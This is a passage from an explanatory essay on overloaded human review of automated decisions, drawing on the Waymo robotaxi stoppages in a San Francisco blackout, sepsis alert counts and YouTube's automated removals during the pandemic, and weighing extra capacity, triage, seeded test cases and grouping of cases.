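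It is less certain that the backlog caused most of the stoppages. Waymo's explanation fits the timing, since The Voice of San Francisco reports testimony that the cars had few problems early in the blackout and that requests overloaded the remote checks by evening. KQED reports that there were 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, roughly one for every 43. But Waymo's account omits the number of requests and the waiting times, and at a hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, but he was also drawing an inference from outside the company.

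Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. In triage terms, the company lowered its escalation rate by accepting more automated decisions. This is sensible if the remote operators nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, but Waymo's account doesn't include the confirmation rate.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

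Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. From three weeks before that patient to three weeks after, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. If the same share of patients had triggered alerts as before, there would have been about 620 a day.

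Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The counts support their impression that alerts had increased, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share of alerts. An operator whose escalation rate rises likewise can't tell from the number of alerts alone whether the extra cases are false alarms or real failures.

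### YouTube with fewer reviewers

When staff stayed at home during the pandemic, YouTube had fewer people available to review videos. The company normally uses software to find possible violations and people to assess many of them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check or let the software remove more videos without review. It chose the second, and for violent extremism and child safety it deliberately accepted more wrongful removals.

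YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and reinstatements from about 41,000 to 161,000, according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The success rate of appeals therefore rose from 25% to 50%.

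This is good evidence that wrongful removals increased, but it doesn't show how common they were. Reinstated videos amounted to about 1.4% of removals. The true share of mistakes was probably higher, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and some who didn't appeal may have had good grounds to. It was probably well below 50%, since creators whose videos clearly broke the rules had less reason to appeal. A random sample of removed videos would have given a better estimate, and a random sample of videos that stayed up would have shown whether the broader removals reduced the number of missed violations.

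### Adding capacity and choosing what to read first

To keep the average time at 14 minutes with 1,450 arrivals a day, the team in the queue example would need a capacity of 1,550 cases a day, 41% more than it has. On ordinary days, 35% of that capacity would be spare, and the operator could use some of it for audits, which can wait a few days when the queue is full. Stopping audits altogether during a shift would be a mistake, because the operator would lose its estimate of misses when the miss rate is most likely to have changed.

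Reserve staff also have to be available quickly. Waymo told city officials that it can increase remote assistance as demand rises, but its representatives could not say how many people it had added for surges. KQED notes that a state law would require companies, by July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

If the team can't grow, the operator can rank cases by likely harm. Waymo has told the city that it now has a system for prioritising operational problems, but has not published any test of the system. Ranking determines which cases go unread but doesn't reduce their number. In the example, about 242 of the 1,450 outputs escalated each day are bad, and experts can read 1,100. Reading in random order would find about 184 of the bad outputs, and reading the new kind first would find 190. If only 2% of the new kind were bad, there would be about 152 bad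 outputs, and reading the new kind first would find 100 of them, compared with 116 in random order. The operator should therefore read a random sample of the new cases before deciding where to rank them.

Telling reviewers which failures matter most may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

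### Seeding the queue with known failures

Operators can add test cases with known answers to a reviewer's work. Airports do this to measure each screener's performance, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such cases also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each answer, raised the share of real targets that the students found without increasing false alarms.

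In the second experiment, the students looked for both T and O. When all the test cases contained the same letter, detection of that letter improved the most, but detection of the other didn't improve at all. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared more often in the test cases. Seeding a queue with known failures may therefore not help reviewers catch an unfamiliar one, and their scores on the seeded cases won't show that they're missing it.

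Results from more realistic tasks are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven changes to the task. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

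Test cases also take up reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues' rate of one test case for every five real cases would add 200 to the queue of 1,000, which would then exceed the team's capacity. It would be better to put test cases in the audit, because bad outputs are much rarer there and 300 audited outputs would need only 60 test cases.

### Grouping and waiting

During the San Francisco blackout, many cars probably needed an answer to much the same question. One answer could cover a whole group of similar cases, as in Google's screening of near-duplicate advertisements. In the opening example, if the 500 new outputs formed 50 groups of ten, arrivals would fall from 1,450 to 1,000 and the average time would return to 14 minutes. But one output in five is bad, so many groups would probably contain both good and bad outputs, and a single verdict would be wrong for some outputs in a mixed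 group.

There is less direct evidence for grouping than for seeding. Wong and colleagues used a simple form of grouping, counting at most one alert per patient per day, and the count still rose by 43%. Cases can also affect one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have needed to free particular cars first. A system that handles each request separately would not show operators which cars to free first.

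The operator has to decide what happens to a case while it waits for review. One stopped car may be safe on an empty street, but a thousand can obstruct a city. YouTube removed the video by default, but didn't issue a strike without human review unless it was very confident of a violation. When Michigan paused its alerts, staff had to recognise sepsis without them, and we can't tell from Wong and colleagues' counts whether this harmed any patients.

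A chatbot's operator could withhold each escalated answer until an expert approves it, which would prevent bad answers in the queue from causing harm. But in the overloaded example, about 290 of the 350 answers added to the backlog each day would be acceptable, and many users would no longer need them by the time an expert read them.
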